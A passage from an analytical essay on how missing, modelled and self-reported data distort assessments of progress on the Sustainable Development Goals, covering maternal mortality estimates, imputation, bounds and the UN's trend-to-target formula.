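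Agencies can also keep publishing modelled estimates after the underlying surveys have become old. Of the 43 health indicators, 21 rely on estimates alone, 15 on empirical data alone and 7 on both, and the estimated ones generally have figures for more countries. Maternal mortality lacks only 11 per cent of its figures, while the share of births attended by skilled staff lacks 62 per cent, probably because agencies model the deaths. Adib and colleagues warn that global estimates can create the impression that enough data already exist, and so discourage governments from collecting more.

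### When the people being judged supply the numbers

Countries report unusually fully on their readiness for health emergencies. Adib and colleagues found only 29 per cent of the possible figures missing. They credit a 2008 agreement under which governments report every year on a standard form, and they recommend more such agreements. But governments assess themselves on this form, so requiring them to report can make the data more complete without making their answers more candid.

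In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2014) looked for signs that incentives had distorted official statistics in Africa. They compared administrative data, which schools and clinics report to ministries, with household surveys, in which interviewers question families. A headteacher may gain from adding names to the register, but a mother has little reason to tell an interviewer that an absent child is at school.

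For primary education they had 46 surveys from 21 countries. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary of the findings, reports that enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the administrative data than in the surveys, which made official growth about a third higher. They found no such bias outside Africa. Sandefur and Glassman's slides also give the rates country by country, and these four examples show how much the average conceals:

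| Country and period | Official enrolment | Survey enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 56.4% to 74.2% | 82.3% to 78.7% |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 81.9% to 98.7% | 85.4% to 87.3% |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 49.3% to 86.2% | 35.0% to 73.1% |
| Lesotho, 2004–2009 | 73.9% to 71.9% | 80.9% to 88.8% |

Official growth was higher than survey growth in 15 of the 21 comparisons and lower in the other six. The Kenya and Rwanda examples have the two largest gaps, and without them the average gap falls from 3.1 points to 1.5. A general claim that African governments exaggerate enrolment growth would therefore be too strong.

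Their explanation is more specific than that, and more persuasive. Many of these countries abolished school fees during the period. Schools had collected money from parents, but now central government paid them a grant for each pupil, so every extra name on the register brought in money. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 points before abolition and grew by roughly 10 points after it. In this case the government was itself misled by the schools it paid.

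The ten-point estimate rests on only 21 changes in 14 countries, and its standard error is 3.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Tanzania doesn't fit the pattern, because it abolished fees in 2001 and its official and survey figures then rose almost equally. A gap can also open without deliberate misreporting. If school becomes free, more families may register children who then seldom attend, and a register will count those children while a survey about attendance won't.

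Kenya's official rate was 26 points below the survey rate in 1998 but only 4 points below it in 2003. If the surveys were right, the official figure became much more accurate, and that improvement created the appearance of a boom that the surveys did not find. Because a progress report depends on changes in the figures, better record-keeping can distort its main result as much as cheating can.

Independent sources can also disagree for ordinary reasons. Dang and Serajuddin show that in India and China, average consumption in household surveys has nearly always grown more slowly than GDP per head. One explanation they cite is that rich households are less willing to answer surveys. A gap between two sources is worth investigating, but it is grounds for serious suspicion of misreporting only when it opens just as somebody begins to gain from it.

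The vaccination evidence has that form too. From 2000 the GAVI Alliance, which funds immunisation in poor countries, paid eligible governments $20 for each additional child who received the full course of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Countries reported the numbers themselves. Sandefur and Glassman used 91 surveys from 41 African countries to compare this vaccine with the measles vaccine, for which GAVI did not pay in the same way. After 2000, official figures rose further above the survey figures for both vaccines, but by 2.3 per cent more for the vaccine that earned payments. Overall, they estimate that the scheme led countries to overstate coverage by 5 per cent.

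This result is less secure than the one on schooling. In a later set of 71 surveys from around the world, official coverage was well above survey coverage for every vaccine, and the gap was no larger for the diphtheria vaccine than for the other four. This was true whether or not the countries were eligible for GAVI's money. GAVI had ended the payments by 2014, so the later surveys don't refute the original finding, but they suggest that most of the overstatement has causes other than a $20 reward. Clinics may count doses given to children from outside their area, or divide by an old census count that understates the number of children.

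A later analysis from the Center for Global Development finds that countries' errors in reporting their vaccination rates used to cancel out on average but no longer do. Official figures have become steadily more optimistic over the past few decades, especially in the poorest countries.

### Checks on a coverage rate

A reader can learn a lot about a coverage rate by asking five questions, and a decent report should answer most of them in its notes.

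- What is the denominator? Find out whether the rate counts indicators, targets, countries or single figures, whether anybody has removed items from the list since the last edition, and whether it includes cases that don't apply, such as malaria in Norway.
- How recent are the data? The UN's 2026 progress report gives early deaths from non-communicable diseases for 2021. Its extreme poverty rate for 2026 is a "nowcast", a projection from older data, and could not reflect a change that nobody has yet surveyed.
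- How many countries do they come from, and which ones? The same report states that 24 per cent of people live below their national poverty line. This comes from surveys in 102 countries, and it would help to know how many of the other 90 or so are at war.
- Did somebody measure the figure or model it? An unbroken annual series for nearly every country in the world usually means a model. The useful date is then that of the last survey or census underneath it.
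- Who reported it, and what did they stand to gain? The best check is a second source with no stake in the answer, even for a small sample. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, points to World Bank experience that independent verification of results isn't very expensive. The question applies equally to AI developers' evaluations of their own models.

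## Filling gaps or leaving them open

When a country's last survey is ten years old, whoever compiles the regional average has to either put in a number for that country or leave it out. Both choices affect the average, even though leaving the country out may seem neutral.

Take an invented region of five countries with equal numbers of births. An analyst wants to know the share of births in 2025 at which a skilled health worker was present. Four countries report 60, 65, 75 and 80 per cent. The fifth last held a survey in 2015, which gave 40 per cent. She has five options:

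| Treatment | Fifth country | Regional average | What she has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the country | – | 70% | It matches the average of the other four |
| Carry the last value forward | 40% | 64% | Nothing has changed since 2015 |
| Use the average of its peers | 70% | 70% | It resembles its neighbours |
| Model it from related variables | 55%, say | 67% | Income and so on predict attendance there as they do elsewhere |
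| Report bounds | 0 to 100% | 56 to 76% | Nothing beyond arithmetic |

Carrying an old value forward is appealing because the value was once a real measurement, but it records no change for each missing year, and a progress report is meant to measure change. Ganancial and Hsieh (2026), in *Tracking the impact of maternal health service coverage on maternal mortality*, used this method to fill gaps in data on 137 low- and middle-income countries from 2015 to 2023. They acknowledge that it can produce a "flat line" where the true figure was moving. Their main analysis still covered only 123 of the countries, presumably because the others had no earlier value to carry forward. They also left out care after birth, for which about 30 per cent of the data were missing. It is common to fill some gaps and exclude other incomplete data, as they did.

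Using peers works better when they share the causes of whatever the analyst is measuring. *Global and regional causes of maternal deaths 2009–20* (Cresswell, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on the pattern in a country's region to estimate why women there die in pregnancy and childbirth. For regions with little information, it also draws on patterns elsewhere. This is more careful than inserting the regional average, because it still uses a country's own data where they exist. It remains a poor guide to a country at war whose neighbours are at peace.

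The peers used to fill a country's gaps don't have to be its neighbours. In *A new set of cluster driven composite development indicators*, Verma, Angelini and Di Matteo (2019) hid 0.5 per cent of the known figures in a set of 1,574 World Bank indicators for 218 countries, then tested how well several methods recovered them. Averaging the most similar cases did best, with a mean error of 0.033 on a standardised scale, against 0.238 for filling every gap with the median. Its advantage was proportionally much smaller in mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes (0.088 against 0.321), because its estimates were usually very close but occasionally far off.

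### Why leaving a number out is also a guess

Imputation means putting an estimate where a value is missing. Averaging only the available values is a form of imputation, because it gives the same result as filling each gap with their average. Some producers take pride in not imputing, but they still do so if they average this way.

Suppose a country scores 80 on health and 60 on schooling, and has no score for safety from violence. The average of the two scores is 70. Now put 70 in the empty cell. The average of all three is (80 + 60 + 70) / 3, which is again 70. The same holds for any number of indicators. If *k* out of *n* indicators have an average of *m*, then filling the other *n* − *k* with *m* gives

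(*km* + (*n* − *k*)*m*) / *n* = *m*.

Dropping a missing indicator from an average is the same as assuming that the country would have scored its own average on it. This also holds for a weighted average if the producer rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. There is no reason why a country's score for safety from violence should equal the mean of its scores for health and schooling. Yet that assumption is built into any index that averages the available scores, as the SDG Index, a yearly ranking of countries, generally does.

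The choice can matter a lot. If the country's true score for safety were 20, its average would be about 53, so the missing data would have raised its average by about 17 points. A government benefits whenever a missing indicator is one on which it would have scored below its own average. An AI developer that publishes only some of its test results can benefit in the same way if readers average the published ones.

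Anyone who quotes the UN's 36 per cent as the figure for all the SDG targets is likewise assuming that 36 per cent of the 30 unjudged targets, or about 11, are on track or making moderate progress.

### Whether the gaps are random

The harm this does depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using terms that date from Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

- Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with anything of interest, as when a courier loses a box of forms.
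- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. Poor countries may hold fewer surveys, for instance. But if the poor countries with surveys resemble equally poor countries without them, an analyst who allows for income can fill the gaps fairly. The name is unfortunate, because such gaps can follow a very strong pattern.
- They are missing not at random if the countries with gaps would still differ after every such allowance, because the missing value itself, or something closely tied to it, helped to cause the gap. A ministry that suppresses a bad crime figure is the obvious example.

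The World Bank data clearly don't belong in the first group. Verma and colleagues found that the share of a country's figures that are missing correlates, sometimes strongly, with its indicator values, and that the dataset seems biased towards industrialised and more developed countries. They describe the data as not missing at random, but their evidence shows only that the gaps have a pattern, because they could compare the amount of missing data only with values that exist. An analyst therefore can't tell from the data alone whether allowing for income would be enough.

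Their comparison of imputation methods has the same limitation. They tested each method on figures that some country had published, so a small error shows that the method can recover figures like these. It is much weaker evidence that the method can estimate figures on a subject where a government has published nothing.

They also replaced every missing value with random noise and repeated their analysis, a check more producers should try. Of the 102 groups of related indicators they had found, 96 appeared again. That is reassuring because they wanted to learn which indicators move together. A ranking of countries would presumably fare much worse.

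The best evidence that some data are missing because of what they would show is testimony. The IAEG-SDGs writes that governments may deliberately limit data on inequality and subsidies to manage public narratives. It gives no figures and relies on another publication for the claim, but some of its members have spent years asking governments for these data. If an analyst fills such a gap with the average of countries that disclose more, the estimate will probably make the government that withheld the data look better than it should.

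### How the UN estimates deaths that nobody registered

Maternal mortality is the fullest example of modelling, and it shows why agencies do it. The global ratio of 197 deaths per 100,000 live births comes from *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025), which WHO produced with UNICEF, the UN Population Fund, the World Bank and the UN's Population Division. The report gives an estimate for each of 195 countries and territories for every year it covers.

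The agencies had 5,727 country-years of data, going back to 1985. Civil registration, in which officials record each death and doctors certify the cause, supplied 3,083 of these. Europe and Northern America account for 1,386 of the registration years, while sub-Saharan Africa, where about 70 per cent of maternal deaths occur, accounts for 92, or 3 per cent. The best measurements therefore come mostly from places where few women die in childbirth.

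The African estimates are still based on counted deaths. Household surveys provide 915 of the region's 1,063 country-years of data. Interviewers ask people whether any of their sisters have died and, if so, whether the sister was pregnant or had recently given birth. But one survey can cover several years, so the 915 country-years come from far fewer surveys. The surveys also count only the deaths that relatives in the sample remember.

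Both kinds of data need correction. Relatives often can't say whether the pregnancy caused the death, so the agencies assume that some of the non-HIV-related deaths were accidental or incidental and remove 10 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa and 15 per cent in other low- and middle-income countries. They then add 10 per cent for deaths early in pregnancy that a survey may have missed. In sub-Saharan Africa the two adjustments almost cancel out, since 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. The agencies call the first adjustment a historical assumption and say they will examine the evidence for it in future rounds.

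Registers have a different fault, because doctors and clerks often record a maternal death under another cause. The agencies estimate that registers correctly identify 71.4 per cent of maternal deaths. If a country's register shows 50 deaths per 100,000 births and very few of them are false positives, the corrected figure is 50 / 0.714, or about 70. If a country has studied the errors in its own register, the agencies use the error rates from that study and hold them constant after it ends. Otherwise, they use the global rates. The sophisticated method therefore involves both carrying a value forward and borrowing an average.

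The model then builds each country's estimate for a normal year in four steps.

1. A regression predicts what share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 are maternal, setting HIV deaths aside. It uses three predictors: GDP per person, the fertility rate, and the share of births with a skilled attendant. It also allows for differences between regions and, where a country has data, for that country's own level.
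2. The agencies convert the share into a ratio. If *P* is the predicted share, *a* the proportion of women's deaths that are due to HIV, *E* the number of deaths among women of that age and *B* the number of births, the expected ratio is *P* × (1 − *a*) × *E* / *B*. With a share of 12 per cent, an HIV proportion of 5 per cent, 10,000 deaths and 400,000 births, this comes to 285 per 100,000.
3. They multiply the result by a factor that pulls the curve towards the country's own data. A country with a good register ends up with a curve that follows the register closely. In years without data, the factor has nothing to respond to, and the predictors determine the change.
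4. They add an estimate of the maternal deaths in which pregnancy made HIV worse.

For 2020 to 2022 they also add an estimate of maternal deaths from COVID-19.

Even *E* is often an estimate. The UN's population statisticians found death rates too sparse or unreliable for a complete series in 117 of 237 countries, so they relied on model life tables, which are standard patterns of mortality by age. For some countries, then, both the number of deaths and the share used to calculate the ratio come from models.

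The agencies publish 80 per cent intervals to show the resulting uncertainty. Even if the model is exactly right, there is a one in five chance that a true value lies outside its interval.

| Place, 2023 | Estimated ratio | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| World | 197 | 174 to 234 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 454 | 387 to 572 |
| Nigeria | 993 | 718 to 1,540 |
| Central African Republic | 692 | 333 to 1,299 |
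| Somalia | 563 | 244 to 1,089 |

The estimate for Nigeria implies about 75,000 deaths, more than a quarter of the world total. If the number of births is right, the interval runs from roughly 54,000 to 116,000. That spread of 62,000 is larger than the combined estimated deaths in India, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan, the countries with the next three highest totals.

Leaving the gaps open would still have been worse. A world figure based only on good registers would mostly describe Europe and the Americas, and would be far too low.

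### Reading a modelled trend as progress

The estimates are much weaker as evidence about recent change in countries without data. WHO gives the example of an anonymous Country B, whose only data come from one survey covering 2005 to 2012. The published curve continues to 2023, and the predictors determine its course after 2012.

Suppose Country B now trains many midwives. Skilled attendance rises, so the modelled death rate falls. It would fall just as much if the midwives had no drugs and no means of getting a bleeding woman to a hospital. Somebody who reads the curve as a record of deaths will conclude that the training worked, but the curve fell because the model assumes that deaths fall when skilled attendance rises.

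UNICEF USA (2025) reported that maternal deaths had fallen by 40 per cent since 2000, "mainly due to improved access to essential health services". There are good medical reasons to believe this explanation, and it may well be true. But the agencies' estimates can't independently confirm it, because access to skilled care is one of the three things they use to predict mortality. For the same reason, averaging the mortality ratio with skilled birth attendance, as the first section tried for target 3.1, partly counts attendance twice.

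Researchers can make the same mistake. Ganancial and Hsieh used the modelled ratios as their outcome and found that higher coverage of antenatal visits and of births in health facilities went with lower mortality. Skilled attendance, one of the model's predictors, had no significant association once they allowed for the other variables. But facility births and attended births are largely the same births, so the facility result may still reflect what the modellers put in. Ganancial and Hsieh also found mortality about 58 per cent lower in upper-middle-income countries than in low-income ones, other things equal, which may be circular too because GDP is another of the predictors. They discuss several limitations, including the quality of the mortality data, but not this circularity. A better test would use only the countries and years in which somebody had recorded deaths.

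Global trends have a milder form of the same weakness. UNICEF's *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023* (2025), a web page announcing the estimates, describes them as "new data" and says that mortality has fallen by only 1.5 per cent a year since 2016. The full publication gives 1.6 per cent, with an interval from 0.04 to 2.7. The lower end would mean almost no progress. A conventional 95 per cent interval would be about 1.5 times as wide and would almost certainly include zero.

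Despite this uncertainty, the world would miss its target of 70 by a wide margin at either end of the interval. If the ratio fell from its 2023 level of 197 by 0.04 per cent a year, it would be about 196 in 2030. If it fell by 2.7 per cent a year, it would be about 163. The claim that progress has slowed is less secure. The average fall since 2000 was 2.2 per cent a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8, which overlaps the interval from 0.04 to 2.7.

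### What GATHER asks of modellers

Health researchers responded to worries about opaque estimates with the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), an 18-item checklist that a working group convened by WHO published in 2016. It applies to studies that combine several sources of data to estimate health across countries or over time.

Under GATHER, modellers should list their data sources, explain how they chose them and describe their likely biases. They should publish the input data in a usable format, or say who holds any that they can't share. They should describe the model in full, including its formulas, report how well it performed and say how others can get the computer code. They should also give a measure of uncertainty with their results, explain any changes from earlier estimates and discuss limitations.

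The maternal mortality estimates do well on most of this. WHO has published the full database, country profiles and model code online, and warns readers not to treat differences between one edition's figures and the next as a trend. Because of this openness, an outsider can find out that skilled attendance is a predictor in the model, and see the problem with using the results to show that skilled attendance works.

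But GATHER is a standard for reporting, and an estimate can satisfy all 18 items and still be wrong. Nor does the standard ensure that people read the uncertainty intervals. The executive summary states that maternal mortality in Latin America and the Caribbean "increased significantly" between 2016 and 2023, but the interval it gives for the annual rate of change runs from a rise of 1.7 per cent to a fall of 1.1 per cent, which includes zero. The interval for the total change doesn't contain the central estimate, probably because of a misplaced minus sign. Most readers will see only the headline, so a producer should also mark on the chart itself the years for which a country has no data.

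### Whose figure should be printed

A national statistical office may find a figure for its own country in the global database that it did not produce and can't reproduce. According to IAEG-SDGs, many offices say they know little about how international agencies change their data before releasing them. They see this as a matter of sovereignty. It also creates a practical problem, since a minister with two official-looking numbers can pick the more convenient one.

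The offices also have a fair complaint about method. If a country's doctors certify deaths unusually well but it has never commissioned a study to prove this, applying the global error rates raises its figure because of mistakes made in other countries.

The agencies' best argument is that uncorrected figures reward bad record-keeping. If two countries both have a true maternal mortality ratio of 70, but one identifies every maternal death and the other identifies only 71.4 per cent, the first will report 70 and the second 50. The country with the worse register then looks safer. Agencies also have to combine national figures, which makes no sense if each country has counted something different.

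In comments attached to the IAEG-SDGs review, they in turn complain that some governments misread the principle of national ownership and replaced global indicators arbitrarily. They add that statistical offices vary in their independence, which can lead to inconsistent estimates. A government that wants to look good has a reason to insist on its own number.

According to the United Nations, agencies should produce their estimates "in full consultation with national statistical authorities", under rules that the Statistical Commission has endorsed. IAEG-SDGs find this consultation uneven in practice. Some agencies send unclear validation requests or use outdated addresses, and some national offices lack the time or the specialists to check a model.

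Consulting countries can improve the estimates as well as relations with them. Between October and December 2024, WHO sent draft maternal mortality figures to the countries that had named a contact, and used the additional data it received in the model. WHO also notes that its figures may differ from official statistics produced by "alternative rigorous methods", which implies that the country's figures may be right.

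The two sides mostly have different uses in mind. Somebody comparing countries or computing a world total needs the adjusted figures. A health minister deciding where to send midwives will usually learn more from her own country's register, if it is reliable. A report can print both and explain the difference in a sentence. The IAEG-SDGs wants global reports to rest on comparable national statistics. Its advice to let countries check the published figures is reasonable as long as they can't veto them. A veto would let governments remove estimates that embarrassed them, and the rule itself would then cause data to be missing not at random.

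### Leaving the gap open and reporting bounds

Sometimes no defensible estimate exists for a missing value. The producer can then leave the gap open and still give a range for the total, by calculating it with the lowest and highest values the missing data could take. The ends of this range are often called worst-case or Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who developed the approach from around 1990. IAEG-SDGs argue that incomplete coverage should not count as failure, and that good indicators for some targets may be more useful than poor ones for all.

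Let *c* be the coverage and *s* the share of the judged items that qualify. The share of the full list that qualifies is then between *cs*, if none of the missing items qualifies, and *cs* + (1 − *c*), if all of them do.

The first section's range of 30 to 47 per cent for the 2026 headline came from this method. 36 per cent of 139 targets is 50, so the bounds are 50/169 and 80/169. These bounds don't depend on why the data are missing, so they hold even if governments hid the worst results. But they assume the 139 existing verdicts are correct, including the one on maternal mortality.

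The distance between the bounds always equals the share that is missing, here 18 percentage points, so bounds are useless when too much is missing. Dang and Serajuddin found 19 per cent of the individual SDG figures for 2012 to 2016, so bounds on any share of the full set would be 81 points apart. For gender equality, the UN has series for five of the nine targets and says that none is on track. The share of all nine on track could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 44 per cent, which is a good reason to report the zero with its denominator.

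Bounds are also bad at showing change. Suppose that next year 53 of the same 139 targets qualify, raising the headline figure from 36 to 38 per cent. The new bounds would be 31 and 49 per cent. Without an assumption about how the missing targets changed between the two years, the true share could have fallen by as much as 16 percentage points or risen by as much as 20.

Quantities without a natural maximum are harder still. In a region of ten countries with equal numbers of births, suppose that eight have an average maternal mortality ratio of 200 and two have no data. If the ratio in each of those two could be anywhere from about 1, as in Belarus, to 993, as in Nigeria, the regional average could be anywhere from 160 to 359. An analyst who is confident that both ratios lie between 100 and 400 can narrow this to between 180 and 240, but the narrower range is reliable only if she has good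 grounds for that confidence.

The same trade is available for the UN's headline. Each additional assumption narrows the range and gives a sceptic something else to reject:

| Assumption about the 30 unjudged targets | Share of all 169 on track or making moderate progress |
|---|---|
| None | 30 to 47% |
| They do no better than the judged targets | 30 to 36% |
| Their rate is between half and one and a half times that of the judged targets | 33 to 39% |
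| They do exactly as well as the judged targets | 36% |

There is some reason to assume that they do no better, since data tend to be scarce on subjects that governments find awkward. But the assumption isn't safe for every target. Three of the 30 depend on the missing data about education for sustainable development, which governments have no obvious reason to hide.

Evidence about particular targets is a safer way to narrow the range. Judging one more target narrows it by about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the verdict. For example, four of the unjudged targets concern gender equality. If national studies showed convincingly that the world was making little progress on all four, the upper bound would fall from 47 to 45 per cent.

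## Judging whether a target is on track

Once a data series has at least two figures, someone has to judge whether the indicator is changing fast enough. The UN projects the change by 2030 at the past rate, compares it with the change the target requires, and calls the result the "trend to target".

### The UN's formula

The United Nations sets out the calculation in a technical note published with its 2026 report. For a series with a numerical target *T*, let *b* be the value in the baseline year (normally 2015), *c* the latest value, *n* the number of years from the baseline to the latest value, and *m* the number of years from the latest value to 2030.

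1. Find the compound annual growth rate: *g* = (*c* / *b*)^(1/*n*) − 1.
2. Extend it to 2030 to get a projected value: *p* = *c* × (1 + *g*)^*m*.
3. Divide the expected change by the required change: *r* = (*p* − *b*) / (*T* − *b*).

A ratio of 1 means the series would exactly reach its target, and the UN accepts 0.95 as on track. If a target has no number, the UN skips the last two steps and judges progress by the growth rate alone.

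| Verdict | Ratio *r*, if the target has a number | Yearly improvement, if it has none | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track or target met | 0.95 or more | 2% or more | 4 to 5 |
| Moderate progress | 0.50 to 0.95 | 1.25 to 2% | 3 to 4 |
| Marginal progress | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.5 to 1.25% | 2 to 3 |
| Stagnation | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.5% | 1 to 2 |
| Regression | Below 0 | Any change for the worse | 0 to 1 |

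Suppose that 80 per cent of households had electricity in 2015 and 90 per cent in 2024, and that the target for 2030 is 100. The growth rate is (90 / 80)^(1/9) − 1, or 1.32 per cent a year. At that rate, 97.4 per cent of households would have electricity by 2030. The expected change since 2015 is 17.4 points and the required change is 20, so the ratio is 0.87 and the verdict is "moderate progress".

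If the 2024 survey had found 91 per cent, the projection would rise to 99.2 and the ratio to 0.96, and the country would be rated "on track". A household survey can easily be out by one point, so two equally careful surveys of the same country could put it in different categories.

The scores in the last column of the table reduce this problem a little. The UN converts each ratio into a score based on how far it lies between the two ends of its band. A ratio of 0.87 is about four fifths of the way from 0.50 to 0.95, so it scores 3.82. For this calculation, the UN sets the upper end of the top band at 1.5, so a ratio of 0.96 scores 4.01. The two scores differ by only 0.2, which is about right for a difference of one point in a survey, but readers see the label instead of the score.

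### What two data points can support

The formula uses only the first and last figures. A country that climbed steadily from 80 to 90 per cent therefore gets the same rating as one that climbed from 80 to 93 by 2019 and has since slipped to 90, although only the first is plausibly heading for 100.

Projecting to 2030 also magnifies errors. In the example, each extra point in the 2024 figure adds 1.8 points to the projection. The effect is much worse when the two figures come from years that are close together. If data are available only after 2015, the UN uses the earliest available year as the baseline. With figures for only 2021 and 2023, an analyst has to estimate nine years of change from two, and for a rising series each point of error in the later figure becomes at least 4.5 points by 2030. The technical note sets no minimum gap between the two years.

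When the world is far from a target, even a large error may not change the verdict that it is off track. Maternal mortality has a ratio of 0.35, which is labelled "marginal progress". If we apply the low and high ends of the agencies' interval for the recent rate of decline to the whole period from 2015 to 2030, we get ratios of 0.01 and 0.49. The label could therefore be anything from "stagnation" to the top of "marginal progress", but not "on track". A producer could run this check on every series that has an uncertainty interval and mark the verdicts that change.

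### What a constant rate assumes

A constant growth rate is a less neutral assumption than it sounds, because it means a rising series gains more every year. In the electricity example, coverage grows by 1.05 points in the first year and 1.27 in the last.

Coverage usually grows more slowly as it nears 100 percent. An electricity company connects the towns first, then the villages along the main roads. The last tenth of households are the most remote and the poorest, or live where there is fighting, and each costs more to reach than the one before. Progress is often slow at the beginning too, while a country builds its first power stations and trains its first engineers. Plotted over time, coverage looks like a stretched S. Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, credits the economists Michael Clemens, Charles Kenny and Todd Moss with finding that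 school enrolment, gender equality and child mortality all tend to follow such a curve.

The compound formula is least accurate for a country in the steep middle of the S-curve. If electricity coverage rose from 20 to 60 per cent of households between 2015 and 2024, the formula projects coverage of 125 per cent by 2030. The ratio is 1.31, which puts the country comfortably "on track" even though two fifths of its households had no electricity in 2024.

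The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN) measures progress against a straight line instead. The Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026) compares the points a country needs to gain each year between 2015 and 2030 with its average yearly gain since 2015. The country in the first example needs 20 points in 15 years, or 1.33 a year. It has gained 10 in nine years, or 1.11 a year, which is 83 per cent of the pace it needs. With the higher survey figure of 91, it reaches 92 per cent. It falls short on either figure, so the survey error that changed the UN's verdict does not change this one. The country that went from 20 to 60 also falls short, which seems a fairer description.

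The SDSN, however, measures progress towards a "green threshold" that it sets for each indicator, and this threshold may differ from the ideal value. If the threshold for electricity were 96 per cent, a country at 90 per cent in 2024 would be on track after all. A straight-line projection is still too optimistic near the top of an S-curve, though less so than one that assumes compound growth.

The UN's formula, unlike the straight line, also gives a different ratio if a statistician records the same facts as the share of households *without* electricity. That share fell from 20 per cent in 2015 to 10 per cent in 2024, and the target is zero. The growth rate is then −7.4 per cent a year, the projection for 2030 is 6.3 per cent without electricity, and the ratio drops from 0.87 to 0.69. The survey that found 91 per cent coverage, which was enough for "on track" before, now gives a ratio of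 only 0.74.

| Way of projecting | Coverage in 2030, if 90% in 2024 | Coverage needed in 2024 to be on track |
|---|---|---|
| UN formula, share with electricity | 97.4% | 90.9% |
| Straight line to 100% | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| S-curve | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| UN formula, share without electricity | 93.7% | 96.7% |

The S-curve in the table is a logistic curve, on which the odds of having electricity grow at a constant rate. Here they rise from 4 to 1 in 2015 to 9 to 1 in 2024. With the UN's 0.95 cut-off, this curve gives nearly the same answer as the last row, so the harsher version of the UN's formula is probably more realistic for a country near full coverage.

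The UN's list includes both shares that should rise, such as access to electricity, clean water and the internet, and shares that should fall, such as extreme poverty, hunger and child marriage. If the target for a falling share is zero, the formula requires a cut of 83 per cent between 2015 and 2024 for an "on track" verdict, while a straight line requires 60 per cent. Part of the contrast between good news about infrastructure and bad news about poverty may therefore come from reporting infrastructure as the share of people who have it and poverty as the share who are poor, instead of the share who are not.

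It is hard to say how large a part. The UN publishes the direction in which each series should move, but its technical note does not list the numerical targets used in the formula. An outsider can recompute the verdict on maternal mortality because the target includes the number 70, but would have to guess the number for many other targets.

### Targets without a number

Most targets don't set a number. For these, the UN counts improvement of at least 2 per cent a year as on track, and gives no reason for choosing 2 per cent.

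A single rate of progress for every subject will be too easy for some and impossible for others. For example, the UN judges target 12.5, on reducing waste, by the share of electronic waste that is recycled. If that share rose by 2 per cent a year, it would go from 10 to 13.5 per cent in 15 years, and the target would count as on track even if the total amount of waste had doubled.

Some series, including total trade in environmental technologies and total resource flows for development, are measured in current dollars. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, they can be rated "on track" without any real growth.

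At the other extreme, a share that starts above 74 per cent can't grow by 2 per cent a year until 2030, because it would pass 100. The target on ocean acidification asks governments to minimise its impacts and sets no number. The UN tracks the average pH of sea water, which is about 8.1 and should rise. If the UN applied its usual rule of 2 per cent growth a year, the sea would be on track only if its pH were heading for 10.9 by 2030, which is more alkaline than milk of magnesia, and any fall would count as regression.

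The formula can also give the wrong sign. One series for target 17.13, on macroeconomic stability, is the government's cash surplus or deficit as a share of GDP, and the UN wants it to increase. If a deficit shrinks from 3 to 2 per cent of GDP, the latest value divided by the baseline is −2 / −3, or two thirds. The growth rate is therefore negative, and the verdict is "regression" even though the budget has improved. The UN may correct such cases by hand, but its note has no rule for negative values.

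Some of the UN's regional commissions avoid the 2 per cent rule by using what they call the "champion area" approach. They identify the region's best performers on an indicator and calculate the average rate at which those countries have improved. The target is the figure the whole region would reach in 2030 if it improved at that rate, either from now on or from the start of the period.

Suppose a region's average on some indicator was 40 in 2015 and its champions improved by 3 per cent a year. At that rate the region would reach 62 by 2030, so 62 is its target. If it is really improving by 2 per cent a year, it will reach 54, and the UN's ratio is 0.62, or "moderate progress". The global rule would call the same region on track. But if the champions had managed only 1 per cent a year, the target would be 46, and the region would pass easily. The method sets a target that some countries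 have shown to be possible, but the target will be undemanding in a region where every country has neglected the subject.

The UN thinks the approach has "many merits" but gives two reasons for not using it globally. Countries differ far more across the world than within a region, so the champions' pace might be unrealistic for other countries. Many series also have data for too few countries to identify the champions, so the UN would have to drop those series from the assessment. These are good reasons not to use champions, but they don't support 2 per cent in particular.

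The SDSN gives every indicator a threshold. It uses the number in the SDG target if there is one, and otherwise draws on other treaties, scientific papers, expert advice or the average of the top performers (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026, *The SDG Index and Dashboards*). For water use, the threshold is 25 per cent of available fresh water, the level below which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization considers a country free from water stress. For income inequality, it is a Palma ratio of 1, which means that the richest tenth of people receive no more income than the poorest 40 per cent. The SDSN's source for that number calls it "an ideal reached in only a few countries".

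This is more informative than a flat 2 per cent, because a reader can look up each threshold and disagree with it. It also means that a research network is setting targets that governments declined to set, which D'Orazio and Gennari objected to. The UN's rule also sets such targets, but less visibly. With these thresholds and its straight-line rule, the SDSN finds 16.5 per cent of targets on track worldwide, close to the UN's 15 per cent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the SDSN chooses its own indicators and counts each one separately.

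For the world as a whole, the SDSN adds a useful second test. It rates an indicator as on track only if it has moved fast enough both since 2015 and in the most recent year. That would catch the country that rose to 93 per cent and then slipped. But a single bad year, or a single bad survey, can also remove an "on track" rating despite a decade of progress.

### How a failing indicator disappears

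The UN averages the scores of all the series under an indicator, then the scores of all the indicators under a target, with equal weight at each step. A good score on one series or indicator can therefore hide a bad score on another, which is known as compensation.

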